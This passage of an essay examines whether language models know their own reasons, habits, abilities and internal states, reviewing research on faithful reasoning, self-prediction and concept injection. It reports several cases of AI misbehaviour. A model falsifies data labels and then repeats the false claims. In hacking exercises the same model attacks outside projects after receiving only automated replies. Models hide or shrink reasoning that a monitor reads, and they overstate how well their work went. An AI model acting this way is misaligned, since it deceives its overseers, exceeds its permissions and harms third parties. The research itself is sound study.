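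If an agent departs from its task in a way that leaves no trace in the transcript, its report could show whether it knows what it did or is only reading the transcript. Suppose an agent does a task badly on purpose. OpenAI points out that this would be difficult to distinguish from a lack of ability by looking only at the model's actions. An agent that only read its own transcript would have the same difficulty, so an accurate confession of deliberate failure would have to draw on something other than the record of its actions. It might draw on the agent's written reasoning, if the intention appeared there. If it didn't, the confession would be strong evidence of privileged access, provided researchers could establish independently that the failure was deliberate, for instance by first training the agent to fail under conditions they controlled.

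Admitting a fault when questioned is also different from not committing it. OpenAI reports the results of a test that Apollo Research ran on Astra before its release, using a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked about its work afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them.

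In a further 20,000 runs, the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. At the earlier rate, it would have falsified about 34. This suggests that the falsifications weren't just random slips, since an explanation of why accuracy mattered seems to have stopped them. The result should interest a rationalist about self-knowledge, because what a system does for reasons ought to change when the reasons change. But the explanation might have worked simply by drawing attention to accuracy. Apollo also doesn't think Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests is substantial evidence about how the model is disposed to behave. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of the samples that it might be in a test.

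### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the text often reads like a list of reasons. If the model acted on those reasons, the text would come close to the avowals Moran describes, in which a person answers "Why are you doing that?" from the same considerations that settle what she does.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave an early reason for doubt in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). On the next question, the models tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and they wrote explanations defending the choice without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models by adding hints about the answer to the questions. When a hint changed the model's answer,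 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

These two studies are often cited together, but they test slightly different things. In the first, the earlier answers were all (A), which is hardly a reason to choose (A) again. The pattern can still influence a model, much as the order in which a shop displays its goods can affect what people buy without their noticing. A model that doesn't mention the pattern has failed to detect an influence on itself, and rationalists never claimed that we know such influences by making up our minds. The second study used hints, which someone could sensibly rely on. If a model adopts an answer because a note in the question gave it, and then presents a page of algebra as the reason, it has misstated its reason. The second study is therefore the more serious problem for the idea that a model's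 reasoning text avows anything.

Even so, when a model leaves out one influence, the reasons it does state may still have influenced its action. A person may choose a restaurant because it's cheap and because a friend recommended it, and mention only the price.

By 2026 it had become easier to separate a model's written reasoning from its answer. OpenAI measures how well models follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as to alternate capital and small letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, GPT-6 Sol 23.2% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, the models were asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol still discussed possible names in their reasoning, while Astra described a ceramic mug, dust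 floating in the air and sunlight crossing a wooden desk. All three then gave the right answer.

The mug played no part in how Astra arrived at the name. Astra wasn't being dishonest, since it was following instructions. But this shows that a page of apparent thought can have no bearing on the answer that follows, and readers can't always tell from the subject matter. If Astra had instead written a few irrelevant remarks about American politics, a reader might have mistaken them for its reasons.

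On harder problems, writing out the reasoning seems to be part of how a model reaches the answer. OpenAI asked its models to solve difficult mathematical puzzles while doing a software task, without letting a monitor that read their reasoning notice. GPT-6 Sol almost always failed some puzzles that it usually solved when it could work on them openly. Apparently it needed to write out the steps and couldn't disguise them as something else. When a model needs the text to reach its answer, the text is much better evidence of what the model is doing than the text about the mug was, though it can still leave things out.

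The range of problems that need written reasoning is shrinking. The system card describes Astra as able to do far more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In one test in the system card, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately little. A developer who wants to know why Astra made an edit can rely less on its reasoning text than she could with the previous model, even though Astra's final reports are more honest in OpenAI's tests.

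### Acting against a stated limit

Reasoning text can still help show under which descriptions a model represents its action. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects that weren't part of the exercise, for example by contributing malicious code under a false identity. According to OpenAI's summary in the system card, this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

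Astra can claim ignorance less easily than a man who pumps water without having heard that it is poisoned. In runs chosen because they were likely to lead it out of bounds, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets the exercise allowed. It often asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, in some cases after noting that they were automated. Astra therefore seems to represent its action as at least possibly outside its instructions.

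However, Astra also often considered that the whole environment might be simulated, and it was. If it attacked because it had concluded that no real project was at risk, it was right about what it was doing, and "attacking an outside project" would misdescribe the action as Astra represented it. AISI says it doesn't yet know how far such thoughts influenced what Astra did. The reasoning text shows which descriptions Astra considered, but it can't show which of them affected its actions.

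To find that out, researchers have to change the reason and see whether the action changes, as a rationalist would ask them to. One of OpenAI's tests comes close. It gave tasks to "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, and changed the circumstances partway through, for example by withdrawing permission for something the agent was doing. The agents behaved acceptably in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which their permission explicitly changed. The other four were ambiguous. Broersen's view that chatbots don't base their behaviour on what they know looks hard to maintain for an agent that stops when it learns it no longer has permission.

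The test measured what the agents did but not whether they could say why, and a rationalist would want both. In a fuller version, researchers would first ask the agent for its reasons, then remove a stated reason in some runs and change something irrelevant in others, as in the test with the outdated specification. They would also need to give another model the same transcript and ask it to predict when the agent would stop. If its predictions were as accurate as those based on the agent's own explanation, the explanation might still be correct, but it would not be evidence that the agent knew its reasons in a way that an outsider couldn't.

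## Whether models can describe behaviour they have learned

Researchers can teach a model a habit in training without describing the habit, then ask the model about it in a new conversation. The model can't learn about the habit by reading a transcript, because its input contains no examples of it. These experiments come closest to testing whether learning a skill brings knowledge of it.

### Habits that nobody described

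In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models could then say which tendency they had, though nothing in the conversation hinted at it. Other models, fine-tuned to write insecure code, produced sentences such as "The code I write is insecure".

The models can't have copied these descriptions, because the training examples contained none. But Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that the result has two possible explanations. The models may have some access to their tendencies, or the training that made them take risks may also have made them call themselves risk-takers. In the second case, the training explains both the choices and the description, without the model having detected its own tendency.

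Very small changes to a network can enable a model to describe behaviour it has learned. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that training a rank-1 adapter, a tiny set of extra weights, was enough. A single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, then reproduced the full effect. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Wang and colleagues likewise found that a model can sometimes describe its new habit when training has adjusted only one such vector.

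If one pattern produces both the habit and the description, it could be the shared representation that practical knowledge seems to require. But a pattern that stands for something like "risk" might simply make risky choices more likely and also make the word "risky" more likely in any sentence, including those about the model. Researchers could check this by asking the model about other people. If it called everyone a risk-taker, it wouldn't be describing itself in particular. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* also found that the patterns were specific to one domain, so a model that can describe its attitude to risk may not have a general ability to describe its habits.

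If a model's description of its behaviour came only from a stored sentence, the description might stay the same after the behaviour changed. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested something close to this. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers to trivia questions can become toxic in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 models this kind of training and then reversed its effects with further training. The misaligned models' ratings of their own harmfulness were significantly higher than the original model's, and higher than the realigned models'.

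So the self-ratings followed the behaviour in both directions. But a model that has learned to say nasty things may also say them about itself without knowing about its behaviour, and would stop when the training was reversed. A rating of harmfulness can't rule this out, because it is the kind of output that the training changes.

### Choosing a condo for Macbeth

A label such as "risk-seeking" also leaves a model with very few answers to choose from. Plunkett and colleagues made guessing much harder by teaching GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini exact and arbitrary preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had a secret random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. The character picked whichever option had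 the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each w is a weight and each x is the option's value for that attribute on a common scale. In an example with only two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −100 and floor area a weight of 40. One condo has a ceiling height 20% of the way up the range and a floor area 50% of the way up, so it scores −20 + 20 = 0. Another has a ceiling height 60% of the way up and the largest possible floor area, so it scores −60 + 40 = −20. Macbeth chooses the first condo because it has the higher score.

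The models saw 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained them. These estimates closely matched the characters' actual weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. So the models had learned to choose as the characters did.

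In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They asked the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, the same question to see how accurately the weights could be guessed from common sense. They then trained the trained models further on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that drove the trained models' choices.

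| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The middle row is the most important because the models had practised only choosing, yet their reports about how they chose became moderately accurate. They couldn't have relied on common sense, because the weights were random, or on rereading their choices, because they had made those in other conversations. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones. People are imperfect at this too. Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the best correlation anyone has found between the weights people report and the weights they use.

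The further training also helped with characters whose choices the models had never seen, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This result is less impressive than it looks because nobody had given these characters random weights. A model that assumes most people like cheap cereal could base both its choices and its reports on that assumption, and another model with the same assumption might describe the choices just as well.

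It also matters that the models were choosing on behalf of characters. A novelist can know that her hero hates high ceilings without learning anything about herself, and a model might know in the same way that Macbeth hates them. The case for calling this self-knowledge depends on whether the model's descriptions of Macbeth's taste come from whatever produces its choices when it plays Macbeth.

### The skill comes before the report

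Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the network to find out. They repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of models whose parameters are public. They trained the largest model only on choices and saved copies of it during training. In an early copy, the choices correlated with the secret weights at 0.82, but the reports correlated with the weights behind the choices at only about 0.25. In a later copy, the correlation for choices had risen to 0.92 and the correlation for reports to 0.83.

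For a long stretch of training, the model chose well for the characters but couldn't say how it was choosing, much like people who catch balls expertly and misdescribe how they do it. After more training in choosing, and none in reporting, the model could also describe how it was choosing.

Practice didn't always make models' reports accurate. Qwen3 models of every size learned to choose about equally well, but in the comparison of sizes only the largest, with 32 billion weights, began to recover accurate reports. Two of the smaller ones tended to report the opposite of how they chose, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain. The delay between choosing well and reporting accurately may be peculiar to Qwen3. In Google's Gemma models, accurate reports again appeared only in the larger of two sizes, but the models' reports either improved along with their choices or never became accurate.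 These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a skill automatically includes knowledge of how one uses it.

The early and late copies seem to differ in where the network stored the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed what training had added to the network, one group of layers after another. The late copy's choices and reports responded to the removal five or six layers earlier than the early copy's did. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available in an early enough layer. A preference stored in too late a layer could still affect the choice between A and B, but not a report.

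They tested this on a 14-billion-weight model that couldn't report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, its reports were useless or worse. This is good evidence that it matters which layers are trained, since the model and the choices it learned from were the same.

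### Comparing how a model decides and how it reports

Atkinson and colleagues distinguish between a report that is accurate and one that is *grounded*, meaning that the process it describes is what gives rise to it. An agent that copies "Fix the date parser" from a request can be accurate without being grounded. To test for grounding, they measured how far the same parts of a network drive its decisions and its reports. The measure works like this:

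1. They train a small adapter on the choices of one new character and attach it to the late copy of the model. They train another on the same choices and attach it to the early copy. Both models choose well for the character, but only the one built on the late copy reports accurately.
2. They turn the adapter up from nothing to full strength. At seven points along the way, they estimate how much each number the adapter contributes is moving the model towards its final answer. Adding up these estimates gives every number an importance score.
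3. They do this once while the model decides and once while it reports, which produces two long lists of scores, **d** and **r**.
4. They compare the lists using cosine similarity, (**d** · **r**) / (|**d**| |**r**|). It is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Across 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both reporting and deciding. In the inaccurate ones, it mattered most at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for deciding.

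These scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's report of how it decides can come from the process that produces its decisions. But an average of 0.34 is far from 1, and the two groups overlap, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's reports are grounded in this way. Atkinson and colleagues mention that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its own preferences correctly through a process separate from the one that produces its decisions.

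The accurate models also had much more training behind them, because they were all built on the late copy and the inaccurate ones were all built on the early copy. That extra training may have made deciding and reporting more alike for reasons unconnected with accuracy. A comparison within one model avoids this problem. In the early copy alone, Atkinson and colleagues found that the characters the model reported on more accurately also tended to have higher similarity scores, but the correlation was only 0.20 and the true value could easily be close to zero.

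### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

An outsider who saw Macbeth's 50 choices could also estimate his weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did with logistic regression. By a strict standard, then, reporting those weights doesn't require privileged access. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) sets such a standard, under which a model learns a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model doesn't when given the first model's training data and the same question.

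Binder and colleagues asked models about answers they hadn't given yet. For example, a model asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" might write "Fuji". The test question describes that task and asks for the second character of the answer the model would give, which in this case is "u". Other questions asked whether the answer would be an even number or would favour the short term. The models had to respond without writing out any reasoning.

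Before any special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same examples to test how well an outsider could predict the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

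They also checked whether the models were describing out-of-date versions of themselves. After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own answers, they trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how it answered other questions. Where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, although they hadn't trained it to predict the new answers.

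Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by *self-simulation*, in which a model works out internally what it would write and then picks out the second character. This resembles the transparency of belief. A person asked how she would finish a rhyme finishes it under her breath. Her prediction comes from the same ability she would use to finish it aloud, and an outsider with different abilities can't use that ability to predict her answer. However, this gives her knowledge of what she would do, not of something she is already doing.

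Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't beat simple guessing about the tone of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response, perhaps because a network can't run through such a long answer before it starts writing. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change their own answers when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

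### A near-twin as the outsider

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder and colleagues' comparison is hard to interpret because Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. Even without any access to itself, a model might predict its own behaviour better than a very different model can, because its predictions and behaviour come from the same training. A fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model, such as one with the same design and training data that started from different random weights.

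Song and colleagues tested 21 models on grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences, log P(S₁) − log P(S₂). This difference shows which sentence the model is more likely to write. They also asked the model for its preference, with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

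The models did well by both methods but often got different pairs right. Agreement between the two methods was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More importantly, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the *same* model did not improve the match further. Song and colleagues also report no sign of privileged access when they asked about word prediction.

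So when someone asks one of these models about a sentence, it seems to draw on what it has learned about English grammar and not on its own tendency to write the sentence. This result is consistent with Binder and colleagues, who also found that models predicted themselves poorly before special training. Song and colleagues gave their models no such training. But it is unclear how much of the 17-point advantage that Binder and colleagues found would remain if a model were compared with a nearly identical one.

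The two studies covered single answers. A habit is harder to predict because it shows up only across many conversations. This may be why Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe AI assistants in general when asked about themselves. A model that saw the exact test questions made predictions that correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Naming the model in the question changed the answers mostly by making them more flattering.

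Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network can learn to report its answer to a single question because it computes that answer while processing the question. But it never computes how often it gives in to users across thousands of conversations, a rate that exists only as a consequence of its weights. If this is right, a model can report such a rate only if it has stored it, and stored facts go out of date. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour made them better at predicting it but also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

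This explanation also makes sense of the success with Macbeth. A model has to apply his dislike of high ceilings every time it chooses a condo for him, so that preference, unlike how often it gives in to users, is active inside the network each time.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a real advantage over outsiders wouldn't be enough for introspection in a strong sense. They set two conditions:

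1. *Privileged access.* The report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone.
2. *Second-order computation.* The report must come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, for example that an answer was a guess.

They think some well-known results fail the first condition. In one experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples and asked it to sort new ones. The model succeeded, but not necessarily by accessing its own activations. Many of the sentences described right or wrong actions, and the groups partly followed that distinction, so the model could have sorted the sentences by meaning. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before setting up the groups, which broke the link with meaning, the model's accuracy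 fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

In another experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to judge the relative strength of two conflicting beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that it is Rome. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier whose only input was the network's initial encoding of the names involved, and it matched or beat the models. In their remaining experiment, on concept injection, models often reported a planted thought when the researchers had only manipulated the prompt.

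The second condition is harder to test. Every computation in a network uses internal states, so using them can't be enough. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network gets too high. The rule could be right nearly every time without representing the activations *as* activations. They would be more impressed if the state responded to many kinds of abnormality, didn't simply follow one cue, and was also used by the model for other purposes, such as hedging its answers.

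On their view, neither of the main positive results meets this condition. A model that simulates its answer and reads off the second character has represented the answer, but it hasn't necessarily represented anything about its own processing. And training a model to choose as Macbeth may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later recalls as it would the capital of France. Plunkett and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

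The worry about stored facts is serious if the fact has nothing to do with the choices, as when an agent keeps writing a sentence about running tests after it has lost the habit. But a stored fact could also guide the choices, which is roughly what intellectualists about know-how take a skill to do. If the network stores "Macbeth hates high ceilings" once and uses it both to choose and to report, then the fact's being stored is no reason to deny that the model knows how it chooses. Atkinson and colleagues' similarity measure can't show second-order computation, but it can suggest whether the model reports the preference it acts on or a separate record of it.

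Singh and colleagues' second condition is also stricter than many theories of self-knowledge require. They apply it to the claim that models inspect their own internal states, as inner-sense theories say people do, and they acknowledge that other accounts require less. Following Byrne's rule for belief doesn't require inspecting oneself, and on a reliabilist view, the rule that prints a warning could give knowledge to something that has beliefs.

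### Predicting one's own success

An agent may be able to repair a parser without knowing that it can, and a developer who is about to rely on it would want to know whether it is aware of this skill. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were good at judging how likely their own answers were to be right, but agents that do longer tasks are much worse at this.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to the ones they couldn't, so their estimates were better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't, although successive Claude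 models from Anthropic did improve.

A model may not need self-knowledge to tell which tasks it will do badly on, because some tasks are hard for every model. In work from September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their scores in different academic subjects. When a model saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with its real scores, but the average of other models' real scores correlated with those scores at 0.83. Models largely do badly on the same subjects, so there was almost nothing specific to each model for it to predict. In the evaluations that allowed them to compare model sizes, Blandfort and Pawar also found no clear sign that recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 describe themselves better than smaller ones, though the data couldn't rule out a small improvement.

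Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts as its failures mounted, taking about half by the fifth, and its profits rose as a result. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

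Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly improved at telling which tasks it could do, and mostly became more cautious about all of them. The models' decisions were reasonable given their own estimates of success, but they incurred losses because those estimates were too high.

Barkan and colleagues had ten models estimate their chance of success after each step of a longer software repair. Only four of the ten, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at the end than at the beginning at telling their successes from their failures, although the researchers had expected models to judge their chances better once they had started work. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident than they should have been as they went along.

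*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents still overestimated their success when asked about work they had already done. The largest overestimate came from an agent running on Google's Gemini, which put its chance of having succeeded at 77% on average but had succeeded 22% of the time. Adversarial prompting reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. An agent that has finished a task normally has a record of every command it ran, so it should have enough evidence about what it did. It misjudges what the work achieved, and Yang and colleagues found that most errors in coding agents' reports were also of this kind.

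## Whether models can report their own computation

Researchers have to look inside the network to check what a model says about its own computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing down any steps.

The model uses two pathways in parallel. One roughly estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit exactly. The estimate can be loose. If it places the sum between 88 and 97, and the other pathway computes that 6 + 9 ends in 5, the answer must be 95, because only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5.

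When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add internally without any such guide. If so, adding and explaining addition are separate abilities, and practice at one need not improve the other.

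The model's explanation is partly right, since the school method also gets the last digit from 6 and 9. The part about carrying seems false, but Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts. The results are therefore better evidence that the two pathways exist than that nothing in the network carries a 1.

Someone who asks "How did you get 95?" may also be asking for a reason to believe the answer. Carrying the 1 is a good reason, and a person who saw immediately that the answer was 95 might offer it too. It is wrong only as a description of the steps the model took. The model might still know that it was adding, just as people who misdescribe how they catch a ball know that they are catching one.

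Another of Anthropic's examples is more damaging because Claude was wrong about what it had done, not just about how. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. However, when a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the researchers found features inside the network that represented this step.

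Some internal states seem easier to report than a method of adding. Before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had chosen "rabbit" as the line's last word. When Anthropic suppressed that concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model could name a planned word, but ordinary text would not teach it a name for its two-pathway addition. Most experiments on whether models can report their internal states have therefore used concepts.

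### Planting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment uses concept injection, the same technique as his planted-word experiment, but asks about the planted pattern directly. It works like this:

1. He obtains a list of numbers, **v**, that roughly represents a concept such as bread.
2. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network, and that he will do so in half the trials.
3. In those trials, he adds the pattern to the activations at one layer, so that **h** becomes **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. He starts just before the question and continues while the model answers.
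4. He asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"
5. In the control trials he asks the same question but adds nothing.

The model's input is the same in every trial, so the text can't tell it whether he has planted anything.

Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

1. *Accuracy.* The model's description of its state must be true.
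2. *Grounding.* The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because developers trained it to is accurate but not grounded.
3. *Internality.* The state must not influence the description by way of words the model has already written.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model must represent the state as a state of its own, and not merely put it into words.

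The fourth and last criterion is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating parts of the network that make it likely to say "love". It might write "I am thinking about" and then "love" without having registered anything about itself. This is why Lindsey asks whether the model detects a thought at all. Stimulating a pattern associated with bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but the pattern has no obvious connection with the word "yes". He regards a "yes" answer as only indirect evidence, and doesn't claim to have found the kind of representation the criterion requires.

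Lindsey tested whether planting a pattern makes a model say yes to everything. He planted the same patterns in Claude Opus 4.1 while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and it didn't say yes any more often. He also tested whether the pattern just makes the model more likely to talk about bread, so that it claims to detect a thought because that is the easiest way to bring bread up. He told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked. It still detected the planted concept in 18% of 50 trials, about as often as before.

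### Hits and false alarms

The table shows how often models noticed a planted concept, how often they also named it correctly, and how often they claimed to notice one in control trials.

| Model | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials | Lederman and Mahowald |
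| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma 3 27B, pretrained only | about 40% | – | 42.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different concepts, layers and strengths. The figures for Claude, Qwen and Llama come from the layer that worked best for each model, and Qwen's best layer for detecting was different from its best layer for naming. Lederman and Mahowald also left out incoherent answers. The first two Gemma rows use a fairly weak injection, and at twice that strength the ordinary model detected about 39% of the planted concepts.

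The absence of false alarms is impressive, but there were few control trials. A model that makes no false claims in 30 trials could still make them nearly 10% of the time. The pretrained Gemma model claimed to detect a thought about as often when there was none as when there was one, so its answers didn't indicate whether a thought was present.

Even the best Claude models failed about four times in five. In one odd failure, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything while the pattern for "ocean" was in place, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the pattern was very strong, models wrote about the concept itself instead of reporting that they had detected it. One that had received the pattern for "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

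Explaining the set-up to the model also helps it a great deal in reporting a planted concept. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. A coding agent that nobody had warned would probably not mention such a change.

### Models love apples

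Lederman and Mahowald argue, using 821 concepts and two of the largest models with public weights, that models do not notice a thought by noticing what it is about. One might infer otherwise from Lindsey's examples of success, since in most of them the model both noticed a thought and named it.

If Qwen had partly identified the planted concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". But 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%.

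Qwen's wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into its answer. Its right guesses came later, after about 15 words when the researchers had injected the concept at an early layer and about 43 when they had injected it at a somewhat later one. Qwen often indicated whether there was a thought at all with its first word. When the researchers stopped adding the concept's pattern once the answer began, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at the middle and later layers. Qwen seems to first detect that something is wrong and then start to guess, while the pattern, if it is still present, gradually pushes it towards the right word.

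In another test, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept, such as "Bread." This improved the model's ability to name the concept more than its ability to detect the injection at every layer. In control trials, the inserted word never led the model to claim an injection.

If they are right, a correct name is poor evidence that a model has access to the content of its state. The "yes" that comes before the name is better evidence, but only of the less interesting claim that the model detected something. Similarly, a person who feels a jolt may know that something happened without knowing what.

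It is also unclear how much Qwen's "yes" reflects detection of a thought in particular. With a pattern injected, Qwen sometimes accepted other strange suggestions too. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought considerably more often than either, so its answers did depend on the question. But part of what looks like introspection may be a general disturbance that makes the model more likely to agree with strange suggestions in general.

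Lederman and Mahowald have themselves become more cautious. They planted a thought in Qwen and asked whether *another* model had received one. For many of the layers where they planted it, Qwen answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. For some early layers, it answered yes much less often about the other model, which they first took as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own states. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it also answered yes less often, and they lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

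### Eight models that noticed nothing

A much larger set of experiments, reported in Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), found no ability to detect changes to a model's own computation. Ferrara took over 78,000 measurements on eight models with up to about 15 billion weights. He gave each model ordinary test questions, such as school arithmetic or multiple-choice science, altered one part of its computation, and asked whether anything had changed. He asked the same question in matched runs where he had altered nothing.

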